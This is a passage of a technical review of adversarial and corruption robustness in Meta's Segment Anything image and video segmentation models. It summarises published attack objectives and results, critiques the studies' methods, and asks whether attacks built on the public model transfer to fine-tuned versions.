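The last goal is the one aimed at the memory. If $\phi$ is the image encoder and $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ are neighbouring frames, the attacker tries to lower

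$$\cos\big(\phi(x_{i+1}+\delta),\;\phi(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. Neighbouring frames usually look alike and have similar features, so the stored features are a good guide to the next frame. The researchers found that the altered frames grew steadily less similar to their neighbours and to the first frame as the video went on, which they call an avalanche effect.

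They tested the pattern on 100 videos from each of YouTube-VOS, DAVIS and MOSE, using 15 consecutive frames per video and a budget of 10/255. Without an attack, SAM 2's average mIoU was above 76%. The table gives the mIoU under attack for the smallest SAM 2 model with click prompts. The researchers adapted the older attacks to produce universal patterns, which they trained with the same settings. UAPGD is a general method for making such patterns, originally for image classifiers.

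| Attack | YouTube-VOS | DAVIS | MOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM, adapted | 64.35% | 62.31% | 63.05% |
| DarkSAM, adapted | 67.51% | 57.00% | 51.96% |
| UAPGD | 42.59% | 53.60% | 50.80% |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.03% | 42.47% | 33.67% |

UAP-SAM2 was the strongest attack on all three datasets, but its lead varied widely. On YouTube-VOS it beat UAPGD, which has no component for prompts or memory, by less than 6 points. The remaining overlap of 34% to 42% is far above the 0.14% that DarkSAM reached against SAM on photographs. Patterns built with boxes and tested with clicks did less damage, leaving an overlap of 45% to 49%. Extra clicks helped SAM 2 slightly in the researchers' example pictures.

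The researchers say the attack consistently harms videos more than single images, and they take this as proof that disrupting the link between frames works, but their scores are mixed. On the smallest SAM 2 model, patterns built with clicks left an average mIoU of 37.72% on video and 42.04% on single frames. On the smallest version of SAM 2.1, an updated release, the order reversed, with 49.00% on video and 39.17% on single frames. Removing any one of the attack's three goals weakened it, which is better evidence that the memory component contributes.

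### How SAM 3 decides whether an object is there

Unlike SAM and SAM 2, SAM 3 can misjudge whether the object a user names is in the image. When a user types "dog", SAM 3 has to decide whether the image contains any dogs before it returns a mask. It does this with a presence score, which Carion and colleagues added to help the model distinguish between similar phrases such as "a player in white" and "a player in red".

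For an image $x$ and a phrase $t$, SAM 3 proposes a set of candidate masks. Each candidate $i$ has a query probability, the model's estimate that this particular candidate matches the phrase. The presence probability is a single number for the whole image. The final score is the product of the two:

$$s_i(x,t)=\sigma\big(\ell_i(x,t)\big)\cdot\sigma\big(p(x,t)\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ and $p$ are the network's raw outputs for the candidate and for presence, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The software keeps a candidate if its final score is above a threshold, commonly 0.5.

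Suppose SAM 3 finds a dog with a query probability of 0.9 and a presence probability of 0.95. The score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the user gets the mask. If a perturbation lowers the presence probability to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the software discards the mask, even though its outline is still accurate. The software also discards the masks of every other dog in the picture, because all the candidates share one presence probability, and none can score above 0.5 once that probability is 0.5 or lower.

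SAM 3's presence score looks like an attractive target because this one number controls all the masks for a phrase. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) builds an attack around the score and describes it as a new and critical weakness.

### Universal Concept Disruption

Universal Concept Disruption is one pattern that the attacker adds to any image, whatever phrase the user types. Its objective, averaged over the training images and their phrases, is

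$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;0.5\,L_{\text{score}}+0.15\,L_{\text{area}}+0.5\,L_{\text{Dice}}-D_{\text{feat}}$$

- $L_{\text{score}}$ takes the ten candidates with the highest final scores and penalises any score above a set margin. Because the final score is a product, the attack can lower it through the query probability, the presence probability or both.
- $L_{\text{area}}$ is the average area of the three top-scoring masks, so a mask that survives the threshold shrinks.
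- $L_{\text{Dice}}$ measures how well the three top masks still match those for the clean image. The Dice score is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas. Two masks of 1,000 pixels that share 800 have a Dice score of 0.8, compared with an IoU of 0.67.
- $D_{\text{feat}}$ is the squared distance between the encoder's features for the altered and clean images, divided by the squared size of the clean features. The minus sign means that the attacker makes this distance as large as possible. Croce and Hein's attack on SAM's encoder used much the same quantity.

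Wang and colleagues trained the pattern on just 100 images: 50 from LVIS, a dataset with a large vocabulary of object names, and 50 from SA-Co, the collection Meta released with SAM 3. They used up to four phrases per image, all naming objects in the image, and made two updates per image, or 200 in total. They tested the pattern on five datasets, averaging the results over three draws of 100 images from each.

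Their main measure is average precision (AP). An evaluator goes through the model's masks from the highest score to the lowest, recording at each step the precision (the share of masks so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the average precision across all levels of recall. If a picture contains two dogs and the model finds only one and returns no other masks, its AP is about 50 out of 100. A mask counts as correct only if its IoU with the real object is high enough. Wang and colleagues use the version of AP from the MS-COCO dataset, which averages the result over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. AP therefore falls when the model misses objects, marks objects that aren't there or outlines objects badly.

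At a budget of 8/255, the pattern lowered the average AP from 59.43 to 18.73. LVIS was the least affected of the five datasets in proportion to its clean score, falling from 64.00 to 30.51, even though half the training images came from it. The budget made a great deal of difference:

| Budget | Average mask AP |
|---|---|
| No attack | 59.43 |
| 4/255 | 56.73 |
| 8/255 | 18.73 |
| 16/255 | 5.81 |

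Halving the budget removed nearly all of the effect. Croce and Hein's universal pattern for SAM had also failed at a very small budget.

These results cover only attacks that make objects in the image disappear or distort them. Wang and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could make SAM 3 find something that was not there, such as a "person" where there is only a lamp post.

### How much depends on the presence score

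The attack works, but Wang and colleagues' comparisons weaken the case that the presence score is the main reason. Attacking only the presence score left the average AP at 57.34, barely below the clean score. Attacking only the query probabilities lowered it to 37.45, and the full attack, which targets the product of the two, lowered it to 18.73. In the example above, the presence probability has to fall from 0.95 to below about 0.56 before SAM 3 discards a candidate with a query probability of 0.9. A smaller fall would lower every score in the image by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged, which may partly explain why attacking presence alone did so little.

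The attack weakened most when Wang and colleagues removed the distance between image features, one of the four terms in the objective and one that doesn't involve phrases or presence. When they replaced the training phrases with an 8 × 8 grid of clicks, the resulting pattern still lowered AP to 26.42 in tests with phrases. Assigning the training phrases to the wrong images gave an AP of 27.71. Correct phrases strengthen the attack, but much of the damage occurs without them.

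Tests of older attacks support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues adapted six of them to SAM 3, using the same training images, budget and number of updates. GRAT, which other researchers designed for SAM and its derivatives, lowered the average AP to 21.76, only 3 points higher than under the new attack. On LVIS the difference was 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is hard to know how much of this gap would remain in a larger test.

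Most of the other adapted attacks barely worked. AP was 56.82 under UAP-SAM2 and 59.52 under DarkSAM, the latter slightly above the clean score. An attack can therefore work on SAM 3 without being designed around its presence score, but not every attack on the SAM family does.

### The test on SAM 3.1

Wang and colleagues also applied the finished pattern to SAM 3.1, and the average AP fell from 45.75 to 13.66. They call this black-box transfer, which is accurate in the narrow sense that the attack did not use SAM 3.1's weights.

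SAM 3.1 is closely related to SAM 3, and Meta's announcement, *SAM 3.1* (2026), describes it as a drop-in replacement. The main change is that it can track up to 16 objects in a video together, where SAM 3 processed each separately. This makes it faster on video but has little to do with how it finds a dog in a single photograph. The pattern removed 70% of SAM 3.1's AP and 68% of SAM 3's, so it transferred without losing strength. Attacks on the original SAM usually weakened considerably even between the small and large versions of that model. The SAM 3.1 result is good evidence that a Meta update of this kind will not stop an attack, but weak evidence about a company's private segmenter with a different encoder. Meta has also published SAM 3.1's weights, so an attacker could compute a new pattern for it directly.

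### AdvPCS and the search for the hardest prompts

Users can prompt SAM 3 by typing a phrase, clicking or drawing a box. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* presents AdvPCS, an attack that aims to defeat all three kinds of prompt with one pattern. Many of the researchers behind UAP-SAM2 also worked on AdvPCS.

Their main idea is to train the pattern on the prompts that resist it most. For each object, they produce several versions of each type of prompt:

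- A language model rewrites the phrase in several ways with similar meanings.
- The click falls near the left, centre or right of the object.
- The box fits the object exactly or is 15% or 30% larger.

Within each type, they select the version for which SAM 3 is most confident that the object exists. They then adjust the pattern to defeat the three selected prompts together. In simplified form,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{j}\;\max_{p\in P_j}\;S(x+\delta,\,p)$$

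where $j$ runs over phrases, clicks and boxes, $P_j$ is the set of versions of that type, and $S$ is SAM 3's confidence. A pattern that defeats the hardest version of a prompt should also defeat the easier ones. With random prompts, the attacker could spend much of the training on prompts that the pattern already defeats.

The pattern lowers the presence score for the whole image and the scores of the individual candidates. The target for each score is a probability of 1%, which is a raw output of log(0.01/0.99) = −4.6. A presence probability of 0.95 is a raw output of 2.9, about 7.5 above the target, and the square of that difference adds about 57 to the loss. Boxes were the hardest prompts to defeat, so the researchers gave the candidate scores for box prompts five times the weight of the others. For video, another loss term pushes the frame-to-frame changes in SAM 3's memory away from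 those a clean video would produce.

They trained only on SA-Co, with a perturbation budget of 10/255, using 100 videos of 15 frames each for the video attack and 1,500 frames for the image attack. The table gives SAM 3's mIoU before and after the attack.

| Prompt | Test data | Images, clean | Images, attacked | Video, clean | Video, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | SA-Co | 87.54% | 0.07% | 68.48% | 0.00% |
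| Click | YouTube-VOS | 74.17% | 0.09% | 85.29% | 6.29% |
| Click | MOSE | 78.90% | 0.84% | 69.12% | 8.17% |
| Click | DAVIS | 68.21% | 0.32% | 69.73% | 7.89% |
| Box | YouTube-VOS | 88.19% | 4.18% | 88.28% | 39.62% |
| Box | MOSE | 86.54% | 7.95% | 75.15% | 25.20% |
| Box | DAVIS | 87.98% | 3.95% | 88.14% | 41.13% |

On single images, the attack reduced the score to almost nothing with every type of prompt. On video with box prompts, the score stayed at between a third and a half of its original value. Box prompts had similarly helped the original SAM against DarkSAM.

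The researchers suggest that phrases do worst because SAM 3 has to interpret what the phrase refers to. That is plausible, but their main results cover phrases only on SA-Co, the dataset they trained on, and clicks and boxes only on other datasets. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the prompt type from the effect of the familiar data.

Extra clicks helped SAM 3 somewhat. Averaged over the three video datasets, its mIoU under attack rose from 7.45% with one click to 20.58% with four, and a fifth brought no further gain. The attack also worked on EfficientSAM3, a smaller model trained to imitate the SAM models, though it left an mIoU of 12.50% on video and 11.19% on images prompted with phrases. The researchers note that AdvPCS may not work on SAM, SAM 2 or conventional segmenters, which have no comparable presence score.

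### Comparing the two attacks on SAM 3

The published results cannot be used to rank AdvPCS and Universal Concept Disruption, although AdvPCS appears far stronger. AdvPCS had a larger perturbation budget (10/255 against 8/255), and the effect of Universal Concept Disruption changed enormously between 4/255 and 16/255. The two groups also used different test images and metrics. One reports mIoU and the other AP, which also depends on how the scores rank the masks and on false masks.

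Both groups ran an adapted UAP-SAM2 on SAM 3, with very different results. In Wang and colleagues' test, it lowered the average AP on images by less than 3 points. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* reports that it lowered the average mIoU on images from 81.65% to 11.58%, second only to AdvPCS. The amount of training is a likely explanation. Wang and colleagues gave each attack about 200 updates, while the AdvPCS researchers went through 1,500 frames 15 times. Training every attack equally is fair in one sense, but a short schedule favours attacks that train quickly. Wang and colleagues' low scores for older attacks are therefore better evidence that those attacks train slowly than that SAM 3 resists them.

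The results also differ for small perturbations. Universal Concept Disruption had little effect at a budget of 4/255, whereas AdvPCS reports a large fall in mIoU at the same budget for all three types of prompt. Longer training could explain this difference too, but nobody has run both attacks under the same conditions.

### Damage that outlasts the altered frames

An attacker may be able to alter only some frames of a video, but SAM 2 and SAM 3 use the same memory mechanism, which can carry errors from those frames into the clean ones.

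Wang and colleagues tested this on 50 videos, each cut to 15 frames, using 200 video-phrase pairs. They added their pattern to the first 1, 7 or 14 frames and measured AP only on the remaining clean frames. They had trained the pattern on single images and did not try to target the memory.

| Altered frames | Clean frames scored | AP without attack | AP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 47.45 | 43.45 |
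| 7 | 8 | 48.26 | 42.95 |
| 14 | 1 | 53.94 | 43.58 |

Altering one frame lowered AP by 4.00 points over the next 14 clean frames, and altering 14 frames lowered it by 10.36 points on the last frame. The damage carries over, but it is small compared with the 40-point drop the same pattern caused on altered photographs. SAM 3 searches for the phrase again in each new frame, so a clean frame probably gives it a chance to recover.

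An attack that targets the memory directly can do much more. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, explain that an empty mask is not enough because SAM 2 and SAM 3 build their memory from the scores behind the mask, not from the final yes-or-no mask. Suppose an attack lowers the scores of a dog's pixels from +6 to −1, while the pavement around it stays at −14. The mask is empty because no score is above zero, but the memory encoder still receives a clear contrast between the dog and the pavement, so the model can find the dog again a few frames later.

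Their attack, AUV, therefore alters the memory itself. Let $\tilde E$ be the memory that the model stores for the altered first frame, $E$ the memory for the clean frame, and $E^{\varnothing}$ the memory it would store if the frame contained no target at all. With $n$ values in each memory, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{\|\tilde E-E^{\varnothing}\|_2^2}{n}+\exp\left(-\frac{10\,\|\tilde E-E\|_2^2}{n}\right)$$

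The first term falls as the stored memory resembles plain background more closely. The second is 1 if the memory has not changed and approaches 0 as the memory differs more from its clean version. For later frames, AUV evens out the combined features of the frame and the memory, so that no part of the picture stands out as the target. The attacker trains one pattern for both purposes, starting with only the first frame.

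Shen, Liu and Ding trained AUV and several older attacks on SAM 3 with a budget of 10/255 and added the patterns to every frame. Each score below is the average of mask IoU and outline accuracy on DAVIS.

| Attack | Full mask as prompt | Click | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 72.1 | 89.1 |
| DarkSAM, retrained | 58.5 | 25.0 | 52.5 |
| UAP-SAM2, retrained | 55.4 | 23.9 | 47.4 |
| AUV | 8.4 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

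The older attacks did substantial damage here after ten passes through the YouTube-VOS training videos, which is further evidence that Wang and colleagues had trained them too briefly. AUV was much stronger, particularly with masks and boxes. With a box on DAVIS, it reduced SAM 3's score to 7.6, whereas AdvPCS left an mIoU of 41.13% at the same budget. The measures are not identical, but the clean scores were within a point of each other, so the difference is probably real. On MOSEv2, which has more difficult videos, AUV's advantage over UAP-SAM2 was much smaller. With a full mask, AUV left a score of 24.6 and UAP-SAM2 left 30.4.

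When Shen, Liu and Ding altered only the first frame, the score on DAVIS still fell from 92.2 to 23.3. Altering every frame except the first lowered it to 9.6. The first result differs from the earlier finding that one altered frame hardly affects SAM 2 because that finding concerned a frame in the middle of the video, surrounded in memory by clean ones. The model keeps its memory of the first frame for the whole video as its record of what to follow. Differences between the tests also help explain why Wang and colleagues found a loss of only 4 points. AUV had a larger budget and a pattern trained to corrupt the memory, and in its test SAM 3 was following a mask from the first frame, with no phrase to search for again.

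Attacking the memory also helps when the attacker doesn't know which type of prompt the user will give. Whether the user gave a mask, a click or a box, SAM 3 stored nearly the same memory, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 in every comparison. The features inside the mask decoder differed more, with similarities between 0.61 and 0.86. The similarity in memory helps explain why a pattern that Shen, Liu and Ding trained only with masks worked just as well with clicks.

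The method was nearly as effective on SAM 2.1, where it lowered one version's DAVIS score from 89.0 to 12.1. It also worked on XMem and Cutie, two video segmenters from outside the SAM family, whose scores fell from above 86 on clean video to 24.0 and 18.3, respectively. Shen, Liu and Ding computed a separate pattern for each model using that model's weights. The weakness therefore comes from following an object through stored features, as SAM 2, SAM 3 and smaller models all do.

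## Are large vision models easier or harder to fool than conventional ones?

On street photographs, SAM handles noise, fog and compression about as well as good conventional segmenters do, but there is little evidence that it is harder to fool deliberately. An attacker who has the weights can reduce the accuracy of all three sizes of SAM that Meta released to almost zero. The most direct comparison with conventional models seems to favour SAM under attack, but it used weak attacks and relied on a conventional segmenter to label SAM's masks.

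### Ordinary damage and deliberate attack

Researchers use the word "robustness" for two different properties. One is tolerance of ordinary degradation, such as noise, blur, bad weather or heavy compression, which they call corruptions. The other is resistance to adversarial examples. For a model $f$, an image $x$ and a correct mask $y$, the two can be written as

$$\text{tolerance}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\text{IoU}(f(c(x)),\,y)\big],\qquad \text{resistance}=\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\text{IoU}(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

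Here $c$ is a corruption that does not depend on the model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many corruptions. Resistance is the lowest score that any change within the budget can produce, and it can be close to zero even when the average is high.

In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) destroyed SAM's masks with a multi-step version of FGSM, then added random noise to the altered images. Noise about as large as the perturbation did not stop the attack, but much stronger noise brought the correct masks back. SAM could therefore segment a very noisy picture but not one with a far smaller, calculated change.

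### SAM on damaged images

*Robustness of SAM* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested SAM under 15 common corruptions. Even at the worst severity, the mIoU was typically about 0.7. The main exception was zoom blur, the smear caused by zooming a camera during an exposure, which lowered it to 0.37. Huang and colleagues found smaller losses with a more lenient measure, but zoom blur was again the most harmful. This may be partly because zoom blur spreads each object over a larger area, so the original outline no longer fits it well.

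Jankowski and colleagues considered such filters too artificial, so they tested SAM on simulated bad weather instead. They used street photographs that other researchers had altered with generative networks to show snow, night, wet conditions or drops of water on the windscreen. They ran SAM's automatic mode on each original photograph and kept the largest masks, then clicked on the centre of each mask in the altered versions to prompt SAM for a new one. The table gives the mean IoU between the new masks and the original ones.

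| Condition | Without drops | With drops |
|---|---|---|
| Original weather | 1.00 (by definition) | 0.76 |
| Snow | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Wet | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Night | 0.70 | 0.39 |

These values come from the paper's histograms; its text swaps the figures for night and wet. Either way, drops did more harm than snow, and drops at night did the most. Jankowski and colleagues attribute this to SAM's reliance on texture, since drops change the texture of a scene while snow and darkness mainly change its colours. Drops also hide parts of objects, which would make segmentation harder for any model. The scores may slightly overstate SAM's errors, because the generative networks can alter the objects as well as the weather. Jankowski and colleagues concluded that SAM is not ready for use in self-driving cars as it stands, but they did not test a conventional segmenter the same way.

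SAM does worse on images that are unlike ordinary photographs. *SAM Meets Robotic Surgery* (2023) tested it with box prompts on surgical images with 18 kinds of corruption and found large losses in accuracy for most of them. *SAM 2 in Robotic Surgery* (2024), a later test of the same design, reports that SAM 2 lost less accuracy than SAM on single images. Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and zoom blur harmed SAM 2 most, and brightness hardly mattered. SAM 2's video mode did worst of all, but some of the difference may be because the researchers prompted it with clicks, which are weaker prompts than the boxes they gave the image models.

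Newer benchmarks cover the tasks of SAM 2 and SAM 3. *Robust Promptable Video Object Segmentation* (2026) assembles real and synthetic videos with poor image quality and proposes a method that uses the model's memory to make the masks more reliable. For satellite and aerial images, *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) introduces RS-OVSS-C, which pairs each clean image with degraded versions and keeps the class names and reference labels the same. This design suits model comparison because any fall in the score must come from the damage to the image.

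### SAM against conventional segmenters

A direct comparison must test both kinds of model on the same images with the same measure. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) attempted this in *Segment-Anything Models Achieve Zero-shot Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, using 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, a dataset that labels every pixel with a class such as "road" or "car".

SAM's masks have no classes, so researchers have combined SAM with a conventional segmenter, either SegFormer or OneFormer. SAM outlines the objects, and the other network assigns a class to every pixel. Each mask then gets the most common class among its pixels. If a mask contains 700 pixels labelled "car" and 300 labelled "truck", all 1,000 become "car". This vote can repair scattered errors, but it can't help if most of the labels in a mask are wrong.

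The table gives the mIoU for some of their models. The corruption column shows the mean of the 19 scores they report for mild to moderate damage. DeepLabV3+ is an older convolutional network.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted, mean | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ (ResNet101) | 77.3% | 50.8% | 44.1% |
| SegFormer-b3 | 81.9% | 66.2% | 49.8% |
| SAM with SegFormer | 73.0% | 59.5% | 51.6% |
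| OneFormer (Swin) | 83.0% | 73.5% | not reported |
| SAM with OneFormer | 80.0% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| MobileSAM with OneFormer | 75.3% | 62.5% | 56.3% |

As Yan and colleagues stress, SAM beat most of the convolutional networks on corrupted images even though, unlike them, it had not been trained on Cityscapes. However, SAM relied on another network for labels, and the scores don't establish that SAM was responsible for the result. OneFormer alone did better than SAM with OneFormer on clean images and under all 19 corruptions. Under coarse pixelation at the highest severity, SAM scored 59.4% with SegFormer and 13.4% with OneFormer. SAM was the same in both, so the labeling network must have caused the difference.

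Transformers don't fully explain the gap between old and new models either. A version of OneFormer with a convolutional encoder averaged 73.2% on the corrupted images, almost the same as the version in the table.

The results for deliberate attacks are harder to interpret. Under FGSM, SAM with SegFormer scored 51.6%, between SegFormer-b3 (49.8%) and the larger SegFormer-b5 (56.6%). SAM with OneFormer had the best score in the table, but Yan and colleagues report no FGSM result for OneFormer alone, so it is impossible to tell whether SAM contributed to that score.

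They also ran PGD with ten steps and a budget of 8/255. SAM with OneFormer kept an mIoU of 53.5%, but SAM with SegFormer fell to 21.6%. For comparison, Yan and colleagues took scores for two conventional models, PSPNet (28.8%) and DeepLabV3 (29.5%), from another study. Against these scores, SAM with OneFormer looks much more robust than the conventional models, and SAM with SegFormer looks less robust. But in Yan and colleagues' own tests, PSPNet scored no more than 18.3% under FGSM, which is normally a weaker attack than PGD. Its 28.8% under PGD must therefore come from a different model or different test conditions, so it is not a fair baseline.

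### When a weak attack makes a model look strong

Some of SAM's scores in this study did not fall when the attacker had a larger budget. With PGD, MobileSAM with OneFormer scored 49.6% at 8/255 and 52.1% at 16/255. A real gain in robustness cannot explain this, because every perturbation that is allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. If $S$ is the model's score, then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/255}S(x+\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}S(x+\delta)$$

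An attacker with the larger budget could have reused the smaller perturbations and held the score to 49.6%, so the attack missed more damaging perturbations that were within its budget. Under FGSM, both OneFormer pipelines also scored slightly higher at larger budgets, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this single-step attack loses its effect on this combination of models.

One possible cause is the vote, which picks the most common class. A small change to a pixel usually doesn't change that class, so the gradient gives the attacker little guidance. Yan and colleagues suspect that OneFormer's way of adapting its output to the task also interferes with the attack. They found that the scores of both full-size SAM pipelines kept falling as they added PGD steps, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks might do more harm. In their abstract, they nevertheless attribute a "guarantee of adversarial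 robustness" to SAM's size and training data. An attack that stops too early can't support a guarantee, since it only gives an upper limit on how well the model would do against a stronger attack.

### Why an equal budget is not an equal test

Comparing models under a strong attack at the same budget can still be misleading if the models perform different tasks. If a conventional segmenter outlines a bus perfectly but labels it a truck, it gets no credit for those pixels. SAM gets full credit for the same outline because its task doesn't include labeling the object.

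Another reason SAM looked tougher in Huang and colleagues' tests is that they average the object's IoU with the background's. Suppose an object covers 10% of a picture and an attack makes SAM return an empty mask. The object's IoU is 0, but the background's is still 0.9, so the average is 0.45. *Attack-SAM* would record the same failure as 0.

A prompt can also limit how far an attack lowers SAM's score. If a person fills 60% of a box and the attacked model returns the whole box as its mask, the IoU is still 0.6. A conventional segmenter has to find the person without a box. *Robust SAM* argues that existing attacks often neglect the role of prompts in judging SAM's robustness. For a fair comparison, a researcher would have to either generate SAM's prompts automatically from the attacked image or give the conventional model the same information about where to look.

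Image size has the opposite effect, because an attack with the same limit on how much it can change each value can do more harm when the image has more values. SAM's input has about 21 times as many values as the 224 × 224 pixel images that a typical ImageNet classifier takes. SAM could therefore look weaker than a classifier merely because it works at a higher resolution.

The usual budget of 8/255 can also hide differences between models. When two models both score almost zero, their scores no longer show which was easier to break. Smaller budgets are more informative. Running Croce and Hein's test at 1/255 on a conventional segmenter, with the same objects and equivalent prompts, would reveal more than another test at 8/255 where both models score near zero.

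### Attacks built on other models

Two early tests suggested that SAM resists attackers who lack its weights. In the *Attack-SAM* study, Zhang and colleagues altered photographs to fool a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images, then gave them to SAM with many prompts. Some of SAM's masks disappeared, but many remained. The study shows only one example of this test and reports no scores for it. Zhang and colleagues attributed the attack's limited success to the difference between classification and segmentation. A classifier needs only one label for the whole picture, so a perturbation that fools it may destroy the features that separate one breed of dog from another but leave the dog's outline intact.

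Jankowski and colleagues tried two black-box attacks on 100 photographs, each showing one person. A separate detector, Grounding DINO, turned the word "person" into a box, which SAM then used as its prompt. The box stayed the same throughout, so the attack could affect only SAM. The aim was to invert the mask, and a lower IoU with the original mask meant a more successful attack.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | IoU with the original mask |
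|---|---|---|
| Many-step FGSM | SAM's weights | 1.4% |
| SIMBA | SAM's answers to random changes | 67.0% |
| EBAD | Several other segmentation models | 96.0% |

They concluded that both black-box methods had failed and that large models are difficult to attack without access to their weights. They also offered a simpler explanation for EBAD's failure. EBAD assumes that the other models resemble the target, but the ones they used were conventional segmenters with far fewer parameters. One had 44.5 million, while SAM has 636 million.

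The measurements also seem more likely to reflect an error in processing or scaling the images than extreme robustness in SAM. For EBAD, the mean squared difference between the altered and original images is 29,549, or a typical change of about 172 on a scale of 0 to 255. A photograph altered that much would be unrecognisable, yet SAM reportedly returned almost the same mask. The paper's text also describes SIMBA's changes as more visible, although its table shows larger changes for EBAD.

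Later work made attacks transfer by building them on models closer to the target. Shen and colleagues' improved grid attack, built on the smallest SAM, also worked on the largest, and Wang and colleagues' pattern for SAM 3 transferred to SAM 3.1. SAM is therefore not generally robust to black-box attacks. Perturbations from unrelated models may still have little effect, but an attacker who targets a private version of SAM can download the public one and has no reason to start from an ImageNet classifier.

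### Does size help on its own?

A larger training set contains more examples of fog, noise and odd lighting, so a larger model trained on it should tolerate these conditions better. There is less reason to expect the model to resist attacks, because ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images but, unlike adversarial training, doesn't penalise errors on images deliberately altered to mislead the model.

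The best evidence in favour of size comes from a conventional family of models. Yan and colleagues tested three sizes of SegFormer with FGSM:

| Model | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-b0 (smallest) | 35.3% | 22.0% |
| SegFormer-b3 | 49.8% | 37.2% |
| SegFormer-b5 (largest) | 56.6% | 49.2% |

The smallest model was also less accurate than SegFormer-b3 on clean images, but only by about 5 points, which explains little of the gap at 8/255. However, FGSM is a weak attack, and larger models may be harder to fool only with single-step attacks like it.

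A stronger attack removed any such advantage within the SAM family. Qiao and colleagues attacked the small, medium and large versions with 20 steps of PGD, and at the standard perturbation budget of 8/255 all three scored nearly zero, even though the largest has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest. The largest might be more robust at very small budgets.

Comparing SAM with MobileSAM covers a much wider range of sizes, from 632 million parameters down to 5.78 million, and both models lost about the same share of their accuracy under FGSM. Used with OneFormer, SAM scored 59.1% under attack, which was 74% of its clean score, and MobileSAM scored 56.3%, which was 75% of its clean score. SAM's higher score under attack therefore reflects its higher clean accuracy. The shared labelling network may account for much of the similarity in their losses, so the result is only weak evidence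 against an effect of size.

These comparisons also can't separate the effect of size from other differences, because SAM and a conventional segmenter differ in their training images, task and resolution as well as their number of parameters. The results are even less informative about general encoders such as DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. To test whether training without labels makes an encoder harder to fool, a researcher could freeze a self-supervised and a supervised encoder of the same size and train the same kind of output layer on each with the same labelled images. The researcher would then have to attack each complete model at the same resolution until extra steps did no further damage.

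## Can an attack built on a public model defeat systems fine-tuned from it?

An attack built on a public model can defeat many of the systems fine-tuned from it, even if the attacker has never seen those systems or their training data. In a 2024 study, researchers used the public SAM to compute image changes that almost completely ruined the masks of a version fine-tuned for CT scans. Attacks usually work if developers keep the original weights and train a small number of new ones, but when developers retrained the whole encoder, attacks failed in one study and worked in another.

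### The single point of failure

The general argument is older than SAM. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, and Jia and colleagues both warned that a widely reused model is a single point of failure. Their argument rests on three premises:

- Many systems share one encoder.
- The encoder's weights are public, so an attacker can examine it as closely as its developer can.
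- Fine-tuning leaves the encoder's weaknesses largely in place.

If all three are true, someone who learns to fool the encoder can fool many systems built on it. For example, one method could defeat both a hospital's organ segmenter and a mapping company's road finder, even if they share only SAM's encoder. Hidden triggers planted in an encoder could also spread to the models built on it.

The first two premises clearly hold for SAM. The second, open access, also helps defenders because it lets more people look for a model's security vulnerabilities, as Bommasani and colleagues point out.

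The usual reply is that developers can also strengthen a shared encoder once and benefit everyone who uses it. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) calls foundation models a single point of failure but adds that models adapted from them might inherit robustness. Jia and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers were much harder to fool when their encoder had been pretrained on adversarial examples.

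This reply depends on the third premise as much as the original argument does. If fine-tuning removed an encoder's weaknesses, it might remove its added protection too. The reply also concerns encoders that developers could release in future, while attackers can already study the ones in use. Jia and colleagues compare a pretrained model to an operating system, but the company that makes an operating system can send a security update to all its users. A firm that has fine-tuned SAM has its own copy of the weights and would probably have to repeat the fine-tuning to benefit from a safer version.

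The third premise is the one in doubt, and researchers have tested it directly.

### Why fine-tuning gets in the attacker's way

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who has the public SAM and the image he wants to alter, but does not know what the fine-tuned system does or what data its developers used. Most earlier transfer attacks assumed the attacker knew much more. For example, an attacker who knew that the target sorted photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes could train a similar classifier and attack that instead.

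Developers who adapt SAM typically fine-tune its image encoder and train a new prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch. The attacker cannot predict the new parts, so Xia and colleagues attacked only the image encoder. Like Croce and Hein's attack on SAM, theirs searches for a small change to the image that moves its features as far as possible from the originals.

The difficulty is that the attacker computes the gradient on the public encoder, while the image will go through the fine-tuned one. An encoder is a chain of layers, and the gradient is a product with one factor for each layer. In simplified form,

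$$g_{\text{public}}=\nabla L\cdot J_m J_{m-1}\cdots J_1$$

$$g_{\text{tuned}}=\nabla L\cdot (J_m+H_m)(J_{m-1}+H_{m-1})\cdots(J_1+H_1)$$

Here $J_i$ describes how the output of layer $i$ responds to small changes in its input, and $H_i$ is the unknown difference that fine-tuning makes to that response.

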